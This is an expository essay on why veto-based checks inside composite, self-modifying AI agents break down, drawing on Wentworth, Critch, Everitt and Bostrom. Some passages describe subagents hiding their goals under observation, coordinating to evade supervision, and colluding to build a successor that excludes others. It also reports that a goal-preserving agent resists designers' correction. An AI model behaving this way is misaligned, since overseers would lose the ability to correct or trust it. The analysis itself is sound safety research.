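# How internal checks and balances break down in composite AI agents that learn and modify themselves

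## Composite agents, vetoes and reflective stability

A composite agent is a system whose choices result from the interaction of several members, each with its own goals. Firms and states are familiar examples. An AI system could also be composite, with several subagents that each have their own utility function and perhaps their own beliefs. Some designs give every member a veto, which is the power to block a change that the member ranks below the present state. The veto is meant to prevent any single goal, especially a badly specified one, from controlling the whole system. But an agent that learns and can rewrite itself may not keep this arrangement. The reasons come mostly from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose.

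### Utility functions and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent gives a plain pizza utility 0, a mushroom pizza 0.4 and a pepperoni pizza 1. An even gamble between plain and pepperoni has expected utility 0.5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed mushroom pizza. The probabilities may be the agent's own degrees of belief or objective chances; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism allows both readings.

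A utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, even if the agent never calculates that value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent fits this description if its preferences over gambles meet four conditions. Abram Demski's introduction to the theorem and the economist Eric Danan's *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022) state these conditions roughly as follows.

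- Completeness: for any gambles A and B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with some third gamble C is at least as good as a mixture of B with C in the same proportions.

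Independence lets the agent ignore whatever two gambles have in common, and people break it without seeming foolish. A parent with one toy and two children may not care which child gets it and still prefer to toss a coin. Independence forbids that preference, because a mixture of two equally good options has to be exactly as good as either. (A composite agent that maximizes the product of its members' expected utilities, the geometric objective, can side with the parent and so breaks independence too.)

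A committee with vetoes violates the axiom of completeness. An agent has incomplete preferences when it leaves some pair of options unranked without treating them as equally good. An indifferent agent will switch from one option to the other if someone adds a penny to the other, whereas an agent with a gap in its ranking may refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers hold that completeness is not required, since rationality governs only the judgments that an agent actually makes. Most decision theorists, however, follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that it be possible to add the missing rankings without violating transitivity or any other requirement.

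### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth built his essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) around one such gap. His example agent prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushroom to a plain one, and a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with only one. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No utility function over pizzas fits this behaviour. If one of the two pizzas had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it. If they had equal utility, the agent would be willing to swap in either direction without being offered anything extra.

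Yet nobody can exploit this agent. The standard way to exploit inconsistent preferences is to lead an agent through a series of swaps, charging a small fee for each, until it holds what it started with and has less money. This works only if the preferences contain a cycle, but this agent's preferences contain none, and it declines the swap.

Wentworth observes that a committee of two behaves in just this way when every change needs unanimous consent. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

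| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni member | Utility for the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A move from plain to pepperoni passes because one member gains and the other loses nothing. The first member vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, which would take it from 1 to 0, and the second member vetoes the reverse. Every move that benefits someone and passes raises the total of the two columns, so no series of such moves can lead back to its starting point.

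The construction generalizes to other preferences, which can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from A to B wherever the agent would trade A for B. Wentworth argues that if the graph has finitely many options and no cycles, the options can always be given coordinates, one per member, so that an arrow runs from A to B exactly when B is at least as high as A on every coordinate. The smallest number of coordinates that works is called the graph's order dimension. The four pizzas need two, because a single coordinate would rank or tie every pair, and pepperoni and mushroom are neither ranked nor tied.

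With olives as a third topping, there are eight possible pizzas. If the agent still prefers more toppings and refuses any swap that would lose it a topping it has, the order dimension is three, so two members are not enough. Some member has to block the move from pepperoni alone to mushroom-and-olive, some member the move from mushroom alone to pepperoni-and-olive, and some member the move from olive alone to pepperoni-and-mushroom. No member can block two of these moves. A member that blocked the first two would rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive, mushroom-and-olive at least as high as mushroom, mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive, and pepperoni-and-olive at least as high as pepperoni. It would then rank pepperoni above itself, which is impossible. The same argument works for the other pairs, so each block needs its own member. The number of members needed depends on how many ways the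 options conflict. A hundred options in a single ranked line need only one member, while an infinite set of options may need infinitely many.

Wentworth takes such agents seriously mainly because real systems have hidden internal states. A financial market is hard to exploit, but in general it has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which in turn depends on the path that prices took. The traders will never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions and stays with the one it has, like the agent with its pizza.

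His argument leaves out uncertainty, and he called extending it to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Economists have proved part of what he wanted. Danan cites a result, by Shapley and Baucells and by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, about an agent that satisfies the three axioms other than completeness. If the set of possible outcomes is finite, the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every utility function in some fixed set gives A at least as much expected utility. The agent is therefore again equivalent to a unanimous committee, though the committee may be enormous. However, all the committee's members use the same probabilities, and the members of a composite agent may not.

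These equivalences concern only behaviour, so a system can act like a committee without containing anything that one would call a member. The unanimity rule also does not determine every choice a committee makes. If the pizza agent holds a plain pizza and can switch to pepperoni or mushroom, both moves pass, and the preferences in the table do not settle which it takes. The choice may depend on who proposes first, or on an influence weight, the factor by which a member's expected utility counts in the composite agent's choice. A member can therefore keep its veto and still lose nearly every choice of this kind.

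### Why a designer might want a committee

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it institution design. He argued that a composite system's goals depend on how its subagents are organized as well as on what they want. Under a strong dictatorship, the group behaves as if it had the dictator's will, and under democracy it may behave as if it had some average of everyone's. A group may even have a will that none of its members shares. Bostrom imagines a totalitarian state that every citizen hates but that survives because anyone who revolted alone would be worse off. A designer who cannot get one goal exactly right might therefore work on how the subagents are organized instead.

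Bostrom's main example starts from emulations, software copies of human minds, whose motives are good but which need to become more intelligent. A few of them receive each enhancement first, and a panel of unenhanced peers studies the effects. The rest receive the enhancement only if the panel is satisfied, and any emulations it has corrupted are excluded from important decisions. In effect, the panel can veto the system's changes to itself. The weak point is the panel's test, which can be validated only on minds no more capable than existing ones but must then be used on more capable minds. Since a clever subagent might also hide its goals while under observation, Bostrom suggests permanent supervision by a hierarchy in which each layer watches a somewhat more capable layer below it. If every layer has half as many agents as the one it watches, the ratio of supervisors to workers is 1/2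 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, so the supervisors never outnumber the workers.

Bostrom thinks it implausible that such a hierarchy would hold in a human society if the humans at the top tried to undo many of the enhancements. He is less sure about software, because supervisors could pause subordinates, delete them or restore an earlier version. But artificial subagents might lack the fear and remorse that steady human institutions, and very intelligent ones might coordinate without communicating, by predicting each other's moves. He also thinks checks and balances could do harm, since they add parts that can fail. The panel members in this thought experiment begin with much the same motives, so they have far less to bargain over than the members of Wentworth's committee, whose goals differ.

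Other writers put the institution outside the agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing collectives of AI agents through monitoring, sanctions and explicit norms, partly because agents that are each well aligned may drift into collusion that no audit of a single agent would reveal. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 22*, thinks that a law acceptable to both humans and robots matters more than whether the robots have the right values. However, subagents inside one system may be able to rewrite the rules that govern them.

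### Judging a change to oneself

A design is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would not choose to change it, either in itself or in a successor. A successor is a later system that the agent builds or becomes. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be reached if the system's future versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a theorem for agents with one utility function and gives the conditions under which goal preservation fails.

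In their model, every action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A policy is the rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

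Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. An agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment types it at once, and from then on regards every position as perfect. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will stay in force whatever it does; it sees no difference between rewriting itself and not, and may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent values an action *a* at time *t* by

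Q(a) = E[ u(next step) + γ · V(all later steps, under the policy that *a* installs) ],

where E is the expectation, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and both u and V use the utility function that the agent has at time *t*. This agent leaves the command alone. A version of itself that was content with any position would play worse chess, and by its present standard that is a loss.

The theorem covers every rewrite the realistic agent could make. If a new policy would act worse than the present one, by the present utility function, after an observation that might occur, then installing it has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An agent that chooses optimally therefore does not install it. The same argument applies at each step, so every policy the agent ever adopts acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent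 can still make harmless rewrites, such as faster code for the same behaviour. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it, and Everitt and colleagues showed that the result does not need this restriction.

This stability depends on the agent foreseeing what its rewrites will do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it also has a drawback, because if the designers got the utility function wrong, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

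The same formula can be applied to the pizza committee instead of the chess player. The committee holds a pepperoni pizza, worth 1 to one member and 0 to the other, and is considering a rewrite that would lead to a pizza with both toppings with probability 0.6 and a plain pizza otherwise. The formula takes only one present utility function. Under the pepperoni member's function, the rewrite is worth 0.6 and keeping the current pizza is worth 1, so the committee should reject the rewrite. It should accept under the mushroom member's function, where the values are 0.6 and 0, and under an equal average of the two, where they are 0.6 and 0.5. Nothing about the committee determines which function to use.

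The natural repair is to do the calculation separately for each member and allow a change only if no member's figure falls. This extends the veto to self-modification and would block the rewrite above, but the theorem does not extend to this rule. A single maximizer that already acts optimally cannot expect to gain, by its own standard, from dropping that standard. A committee may well gain, because vetoes also block swaps that would hurt one member slightly and benefit another greatly. If the members can agree on a contract that shares such gains, all of them may vote to give up their vetoes. The calculation also does not apply to ordinary learning. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent whose behaviour shifts as it learns still follows one fixed policy, so there is no rewrite for members to vote on.

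A committee with vetoes can break down in four ways. Learning can shift influence to one member until the others' vetoes hardly affect what the system does. The members can trade away their vetoes for a share of the gains those vetoes were blocking. The committee can merge into a single utility maximizer that gives each member's utility a fixed weight instead of requiring each member's consent. Finally, some members can form a coalition and build a successor in which the others have no say.

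## How learning concentrates influence in one member

The members of a composite agent may disagree about facts as well as goals. If they have to settle in advance how the agent will act, each can gain, by its own estimate, from a deal that favours whichever of them turns out to be right. Over many observations, such deals move influence toward the member that predicts best. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch proved that every Pareto optimal policy has to work this way. (A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another.) He gave the proof again with Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

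The players in the model are people, companies or states that jointly build a machine to act for them. But the proof uses only the players' beliefs and utility functions, so it also applies to members of a single system, as long as they choose the whole policy together before the first observation.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split.

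A robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can't make its choice depend on the cake's colour. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake, so once the robot sees it, the robot maximizes the same weighted sum whether the cake is red or green. Bob's weight is one minus Alice's, so the choice depends only on hers.

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
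|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Halves it or gives it to Bob (a tie) | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Halves it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Halves it or gives it to Alice (a tie) | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3, the robot could break the tie by colour, halving a red cake and giving Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29, so this helps only Bob. No fixed weight gives both of them more than 20.

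Whether vetoes would block the bet depends on the default outcome. Suppose the robot halves the cake unless both owners accept something else, and they can still object after seeing the colour. The loser will object, because its share would fall from 20 to 0. Each owner then ends up with 20 and, by its own estimate, gives up 7 by keeping the veto. If nobody gets any cake by default, the bet goes through, because the loser would get 0 either way and has no grounds for a veto.

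### Why the weights have to move

For two members, the proof begins with a picture. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities that members 1 and 2 assign to it, each using its own beliefs. The agent can also toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one policy or another depending on the result, and the point for this mixture lies on the line between the two policies' points. The points therefore form a convex set, which has no dents or holes. On the upper right edge of such a set, neither coordinate can rise without the other falling, and every point there maximizes some weighted sum of the two. So for every Pareto optimal policy there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, such that the policy maximizes

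w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂].

These weights are fixed, but the expectations are the ones that the members hold before they have observed anything.

The weights can be read as probabilities once they are scaled to add up to 1. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on i, the world works as member i believes and the utility function is Uᵢ. The expected utility of a policy in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above. A Pareto optimal policy for two members is therefore an optimal policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.

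Bayes' rule supplies the rest. An optimal single agent picks, after each series of observations, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has seen, and what it has seen is also evidence about the coin. If member 1 gave the observations *o* probability P₁(*o*) and member 2 gave them P₂(*o*), the odds that the coin landed on 1 are now w₁P₁(*o*) to w₂P₂(*o*). The agent therefore picks the action *a* that maximizes

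w₁ · P₁(*o*) · E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] + w₂ · P₂(*o*) · E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*].

Each member's influence weight changes in proportion to the probability that member assigned to the observations. P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are the probabilities of the observations given the agent's actions, so those actions do not count as evidence for either member. If the members have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, leaving the fixed weights in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

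In the cake example, equal weights become a ratio of 9 to 1 when a red cake appears. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's, so she gets all of it. The same bet results from any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. With milder disagreement, say 60% against 40%, one red cake raises the ratio only to 1.5 to 1, and the robot still halves the cake. But if a second cake is also red, the ratio reaches 2.25 to 1 and Alice gets all of that cake.

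The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the players have to bargain. Each will compare any offer with what it could get alone. Critch also assumes that the players know one another's beliefs and still disagree. This is unrealistic if one has seen things the other has not, because the less informed player would want to revise its forecasts. He suggests that this player might trade some of its weight for the information.

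Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the theorem into a framework for learning agents in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They also implemented a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a simple environment. A published conference review describes the main result as theoretical, which seems fair. An agent designed around the theorem can show that the rule is workable, but it is no evidence that a system whose internal organization emerges from training would shift influence in the same way.

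### How fast one member takes over

Suppose an event happens 60% of the time. Member 1 gives it probability 0.6, member 2 gives it 0.5, and they start with equal weights. Whenever the event happens, the ratio of member 1's weight to member 2's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Whenever it fails to happen, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

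0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per observation. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, a ratio of 100 to 1 takes about 229 observations. After 1,000 observations the typical ratio is more than 500 million to 1.

The speed depends heavily on how wrong the second member is.

| Member 2's probability (true frequency 0.6) | Average growth of the log ratio per observation | Observations to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
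| 0.9 | 0.311 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 229 |
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | About 22,000 |

For small errors, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so an error one tenth as large makes the process about a hundred times slower. Luck also matters early on. After 229 observations, the less accurate member is still ahead in about 7% of runs.

The figure of 229 also assumes that member 2 keeps forecasting 0.5 regardless of the evidence. A member that learns from the same data falls behind far more slowly, because its later forecasts are nearly as good as its rival's. If member 2 starts by treating every frequency as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, member 1 needs roughly 40,000 observations to gain a lead of 100 to 1. Influence therefore concentrates rapidly when the other members don't learn from the evidence or can't represent the truth at all.

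None of this removes anyone's veto. But suppose influence weights decide which topping the pizza committee adds to a plain pizza, and the pepperoni member outweighs the mushroom member 100 to 1. The mushroom member then gets its topping only if it has more than 100 times as much at stake. Once the committee has a pepperoni pizza, the veto doesn't help the mushroom member, because a veto protects only what a member already has and this member has no mushrooms to protect.

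### Betting a share of wealth

Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much to stake, follows the same arithmetic. A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. If it can take either side of every bet at a fair price, it does this by dividing all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. Let *m* be the price of a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. A bettor who gives the event probability *p* spends a share *p* of its wealth on these tickets, and if the event happens, its wealth is multiplied by *p*/*m*. When two bettors face the same price, *m* cancels, so the ratio of their wealths is multiplied by *p*₁/*p*₂, just as the ratio of influence weights is.

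In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022), Scott Garrabrant describes a case in which he and a friend each have 100 dollars to bet on a coin. He gives heads a 60% chance, and the friend gives it 10%. At even odds, he puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, a net bet of 20 on heads, while the friend makes a net bet of 80 on tails. The coin lands heads, leaving him with 120 dollars and the friend with 20. This 6 to 1 ratio equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads.

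Garrabrant then adds a third bettor, who has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. She bets 60 dollars on tails, which equals their net bet. She loses, leaving her with 140 dollars, the same as their combined total, and her new probability for heads is 37/70. Her next bet again matches their net bet. Together, the two original bettors act like one person who learns, even though neither changes their mind, and this learning consists entirely of money passing between them.

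Garrabrant sees Kelly betting as proportional representation, since each hypothesis controls a share of the money in proportion to its credibility. He contrasts it with staking everything on the most likely outcome, which would have ruined his friend in a single toss. A Kelly bettor never goes broke on an outcome it gave some probability, but one that keeps predicting worse than the others still gradually loses nearly all of its share.

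A bettor with poor judgement can protect its wealth by adopting the market price *m* as its own probability *p*, which keeps its wealth the same whatever happens. "Half Kelly" betting, in which people stake half of what the rule recommends, goes partway toward this. In Garrabrant's account, the bettor acts as if it applied its own view to half its money and kept the other half out of the market. Likewise, if a member of a composite agent copies the group's pooled forecasts, its weight relative to the group as a whole stays the same.

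### Which traders survive in a market

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley ask whether markets shift wealth to the traders with the best beliefs. They show that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine which traders survive in the long run, regardless of what the traders want to do with their wealth. The result covers complete markets, in which traders can bet on every future event.

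Their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) gives a formula for when each event is independent of the last. A trader's survival index is ln β − D, where β is its discount factor (the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one) and D is the average rate at which a perfectly accurate forecaster would pull ahead of it. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. In the example above, D is 0 for the trader who says 0.6 and 0.020 for the trader who says 0.5. If both have the same discount factor, the first takes over. But if the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.98, their indices are −0.051 and −0.040, and the accurate trader vanishes because it spends its wealth too quickly.

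If no trader has correct beliefs, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth still takes over, and prices settle at its mistaken estimate. Among Bayesian traders who will all learn the truth eventually, the market favours those with fewer parameters to estimate. So in a composite agent, a member that starts with an open mind can lose influence to one that started with a narrower view and happened to be right.

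Wealth can also become concentrated when traders are equally accurate. Suppose one trader assigns a fair coin a 0.4 probability of heads and another assigns it 0.6. Neither has an advantage on average, so the logarithm of their wealth ratio moves up and down at random, in swings that widen over time. After 100 tosses, there is about a 27% chance that one is at least 100 times as rich as the other. Blume and Easley prove that, for traders like these, each one's share of the total wealth repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

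These results can fail when markets are incomplete. The survey describes two traders who buy the same asset from a third each period. One correctly expects to double its money, and the other expects to triple it. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate trader has no other asset with which to bet against the optimist's forecast. The accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from one half to below 2% in ten periods. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing assets makes the optimist's share shrink toward zero instead. In an economy that grows without limit, the shape of traders' utility functions also matters, and a less accurate trader may win even in a complete market.

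If a composite agent's policy can depend on every observation, its members can bet with each other on any of them, as traders can in a complete market. A designer could try to stop influence from concentrating by restricting what the policy depends on, for example by forbidding changes in the weights. That would stop the members from settling bets, but the case of the optimist suggests that influence could still move for some other reason, and toward a member with worse forecasts.

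A member may also keep its share without having any effect. The survey reports a result by Condie (2008) about traders so averse to unknown odds that they may hold only risk-free assets. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, such a trader can survive alongside an accurate one, but the accurate trader sets the prices. Similarly, a member that stays out of every bet might keep its holdings but have no say in what the agent does next.

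### Good forecasts and good goals

Under the theorem, the more accurately a member forecasts, the more the agent serves that member's goals, even though a member can be right about the world without wanting the right things. Critch notes that the proof ties the two together artificially, using a hidden coin that he calls a fiction. The coin determines whether member 1 or member 2 has both the correct beliefs about the world and the correct utility function. He also suggests that someone whose priorities shifted in this way might feel that they had found the answer to a moral question.

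Tying members' influence to their predictions could be harmful in a system meant to be safe. An agent might have one member that cares about avoiding accidents and another that cares about output. Suppose accidents happen once in 1,000 steps, but the cautious member puts the rate at 1 in 100 and the output member puts it at 1 in 10,000, so both are wrong by a factor of ten. Each step without an accident raises the output member's relative weight by 1%, because 0.9999/0.99 = 1.01. After 463 such steps it leads by 100 to 1, and the chance of getting that far without an accident is 63%. One accident would then erase this lead, because the cautious member gave it 100 times the probability, but the accident would already have happened under a policy that gave the cautious member's goals very little weight.

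The observations that change the weights can also be trivial. The cake's colour affects nobody's enjoyment, and in Critch's first version of the example the disagreement is only about what tint the robot's sensors will register. A member that predicts camera noise well gains influence over everything the agent does, and this may happen quickly because sensors produce many observations.

The bargain can look bad to an outsider, even by the members' own goals. If the cake is red 90% of the time, Bob expects 27 from the bet but gets 3 on average. Whatever the colour, one owner gets 30 and the other gets 0, for a total of 30, while an even split would give them a total of 40. The bet is Pareto optimal only because each owner judges it by beliefs that the other thinks are wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for ranking markets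 when traders' beliefs differ, including markets with borrowing limits or transaction costs. A designer who trusts neither member's forecasts has a similar reason to limit the bets the members can make.

### Influence secured early

In *Coalitional agency* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues instead that even "dumb" subagents may keep significant influence while others become highly intelligent, because they locked it in earlier. He compares them to childhood goals that still affect what an adult does. He assumes that goals act like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. In his account, the agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and its more particular ones determines how they develop. Outside incentives affect the bargaining but don't dominate it. Ngo describes this account as speculative.

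In the theorem, influence secured early is a large starting weight, which can only delay a member's loss of influence. If the member that predicts 0.5 starts with 1,000 times the weight of the member that predicts 0.6, its lead disappears after 343 observations on average. After another 229, it trails by 100 to 1. A starting lead ten times as large lasts only about 114 observations longer.

Ngo's claim is more plausible if the less capable member is no worse at forecasting. Members of one system might share a model of the world and differ only in their goals and their skill at pursuing them. Under the theorem, their weights then stay fixed, so early influence lasts. A member with a poor model could get much the same result by adopting the others' forecasts, though they might demand some of its weight in exchange. It would also have to be willing to give up its old model, which is harder when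 its goals depend on that model. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to reach heaven and then learns that souls do not exist. Under the theorem, the agent evaluates each member's goals using that member's own model, so it would keep serving a member like this as if heaven existed, but give it less and less weight as its predictions failed.

A member with a small weight may also still do well. Ngo points out that a more capable agent has more resources, so it can usually satisfy its earlier selves with a small share of them. Whether it does so under the theorem depends on the utility functions. In the cake example, anyone with less than a third of the total weight gets nothing. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of a member's resources, the agent divides resources in proportion to weight, so a member with 1% of the weight gets 1% of the resources. The member that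 predicts 0.5 loses about 2% of its weight per observation in the long run. If total resources grow faster than that, it ends up with more resources even though its share shrinks toward zero.

Early influence could also survive if the members had agreed to keep the weights fixed whatever they observed. But as long as they disagree strongly enough, they can all expect to gain by replacing that agreement with a bet, as Alice and Bob do. Ngo worries about enforcement, because later versions of an agent will be under pressure to break commitments made by earlier, less capable versions. The only reason he gives for keeping them, which he offers tentatively, is that an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises can hardly expect its successors to keep its own. The bets need enforcement just as much. Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract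 after its bets have been settled, and a member that has lost most of its weight but still has its veto has a strong reason to refuse.

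## How members trade their vetoes away

The bets in the previous section shift influence but leave every veto in place. Members can also bargain over the vetoes themselves, because two vetoes that each protect their owner may together leave both worse off.

An example is a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, that accepts an offer only if neither objects. One offer would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would have as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob one of her peppers, leaving each with a gain of one pepper.

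Members don't need the side payment if they can commit in advance. Suppose the market will receive one of two offers with equal probability. Under one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses a dollar. Under the other, Bob gains the million and Alice loses the dollar. If both keep their vetoes, whoever would lose the dollar blocks the offer and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50.

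In 2019 John Wentworth used markets as his example of a system that nobody can exploit but that has no utility function. The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that he had considered only swaps of goods and overlooked contracts. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that members with vetoes will tend to make contracts that give the group complete preferences. The argument requires members that can recognize a joint gain and arrange to share it, which a pancreas and a thalamus don't do with the body's energy, even if both might benefit.

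### A contract over pizza

The essay's example is a committee of two, David and John, who share one pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Sometimes someone offers to swap the current pizza for another, and the committee accepts only if both members prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch away from it, so the committee ranks anchovy neither above nor below the other two. These gaps can't be ties, because if anchovy tied with both mushroom and pepperoni, those two would have to tie with each other, and both members prefer pepperoni.

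Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete when it prefers some option B to some option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. The four-pizza committee from the first section doesn't have this pattern, because pepperoni and mushroom are its only unranked pair. It can be described as a utility maximizer that gives those two pizzas the same utility and doesn't swap equals. Adding olives to the menu creates the pattern, because the committee prefers mushroom-and-olive to mushroom but has no preference between pepperoni and either one. Adding money also creates it if the committee refuses to give up a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, with or without a penny added.

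Suppose David and John sign a contract before any offer arrives. John will stop vetoing the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David will stop vetoing the move from anchovy to pepperoni. They start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then get a single offer of anchovy or pepperoni, also with equal probability.

| | With both vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with mushroom | 1/4 | 0 |
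| Chance of ending with pepperoni | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of ending with anchovy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| David expects | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John expects | 1.75 | 2.0 |

The contract makes anchovy more likely when they start with mushroom and less likely when they start with anchovy. These two changes cancel, so the net effect is to move a quarter of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members like.

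They have to sign before they know which pizza they hold, though. If they know it's mushroom, the contract lowers John's expectation from 2.5 to 2.0, and he won't sign. If they know it's anchovy, it lowers David's from 3 to 2.5, and he won't sign.

### Finding terms that both accept

The balance in that example depends on how often each offer comes up. If three offers in four are pepperoni and one in four is anchovy, David expects 2.375 and John 1.875 with vetoes. The same contract would lower David's expectation to 2.25, because he would make his concession three times as often as John would make his.

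Wentworth and Lorell fix this by making the contract random. As soon as David and John sign, a lottery decides which vetoes lapse. If John's veto lapses for certain and David's lapses with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at one half. David's expected utility is then 2.5 and John's is 2.0.

The general proof works the same way. For any A, B and C in the pattern above, the members add a preference for C over A with probability *p* and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. C becomes continuously more common as *p* rises and continuously less common as *q* rises. The next step is to check whether C is more or less common when both are 1 than it was under the vetoes.

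- If it is more common, keep *q* at 1 and lower *p*. When *p* reaches 0, C is less common than it was, so at some value in between it is exactly as common as before. (This is the intermediate value theorem: a quantity that changes without jumps passes through every value between its endpoints.)
- If it is less common, keep *p* at 1 and lower *q* until C is back at its old frequency. In the example, this happens at *q* = 1/3.

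C then comes up as often as before, and some probability has moved from A to B, a change no member objects to. The members gain only if both swaps have some chance of being offered. If nobody ever offers anchovy to a committee that holds mushroom, John has nothing to trade. Moving probability from A to B could also change which offers the committee accepts later. Wentworth and Lorell expect these later effects to be good for the members on the whole, once each member's valuation of a pizza includes what the committee can trade it for.

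Usually, many contracts pass the test. If three in four offers are pepperoni and John's veto is gone, both members gain as long as David's veto lapses with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. Within that range, David prefers a lower probability and John a higher one. The proof shows that a deal exists, but the members still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

Whatever the outcome of the lottery, one of the two members will wish he could cancel the contract. Two times in three, David keeps his veto while John loses his, and John's expectation drops to 1.75, below the 1.875 he had under the vetoes. The rest of the time, both lose their vetoes, and David would have done better without the contract. The contract therefore works only if something holds the member who regrets it to its terms. The bets on the cake had the same weakness.

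### Where the contracts lead

Wentworth and Lorell combine this with a second result, that a utility function describes any preferences without strong incompleteness. To build the function, they group options with no preference between them. If one option in a group beats an option in another group, every option in the first group must beat every option in the second, since any exception would produce the pattern of A, B and C. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and numbering them in order gives the utilities.

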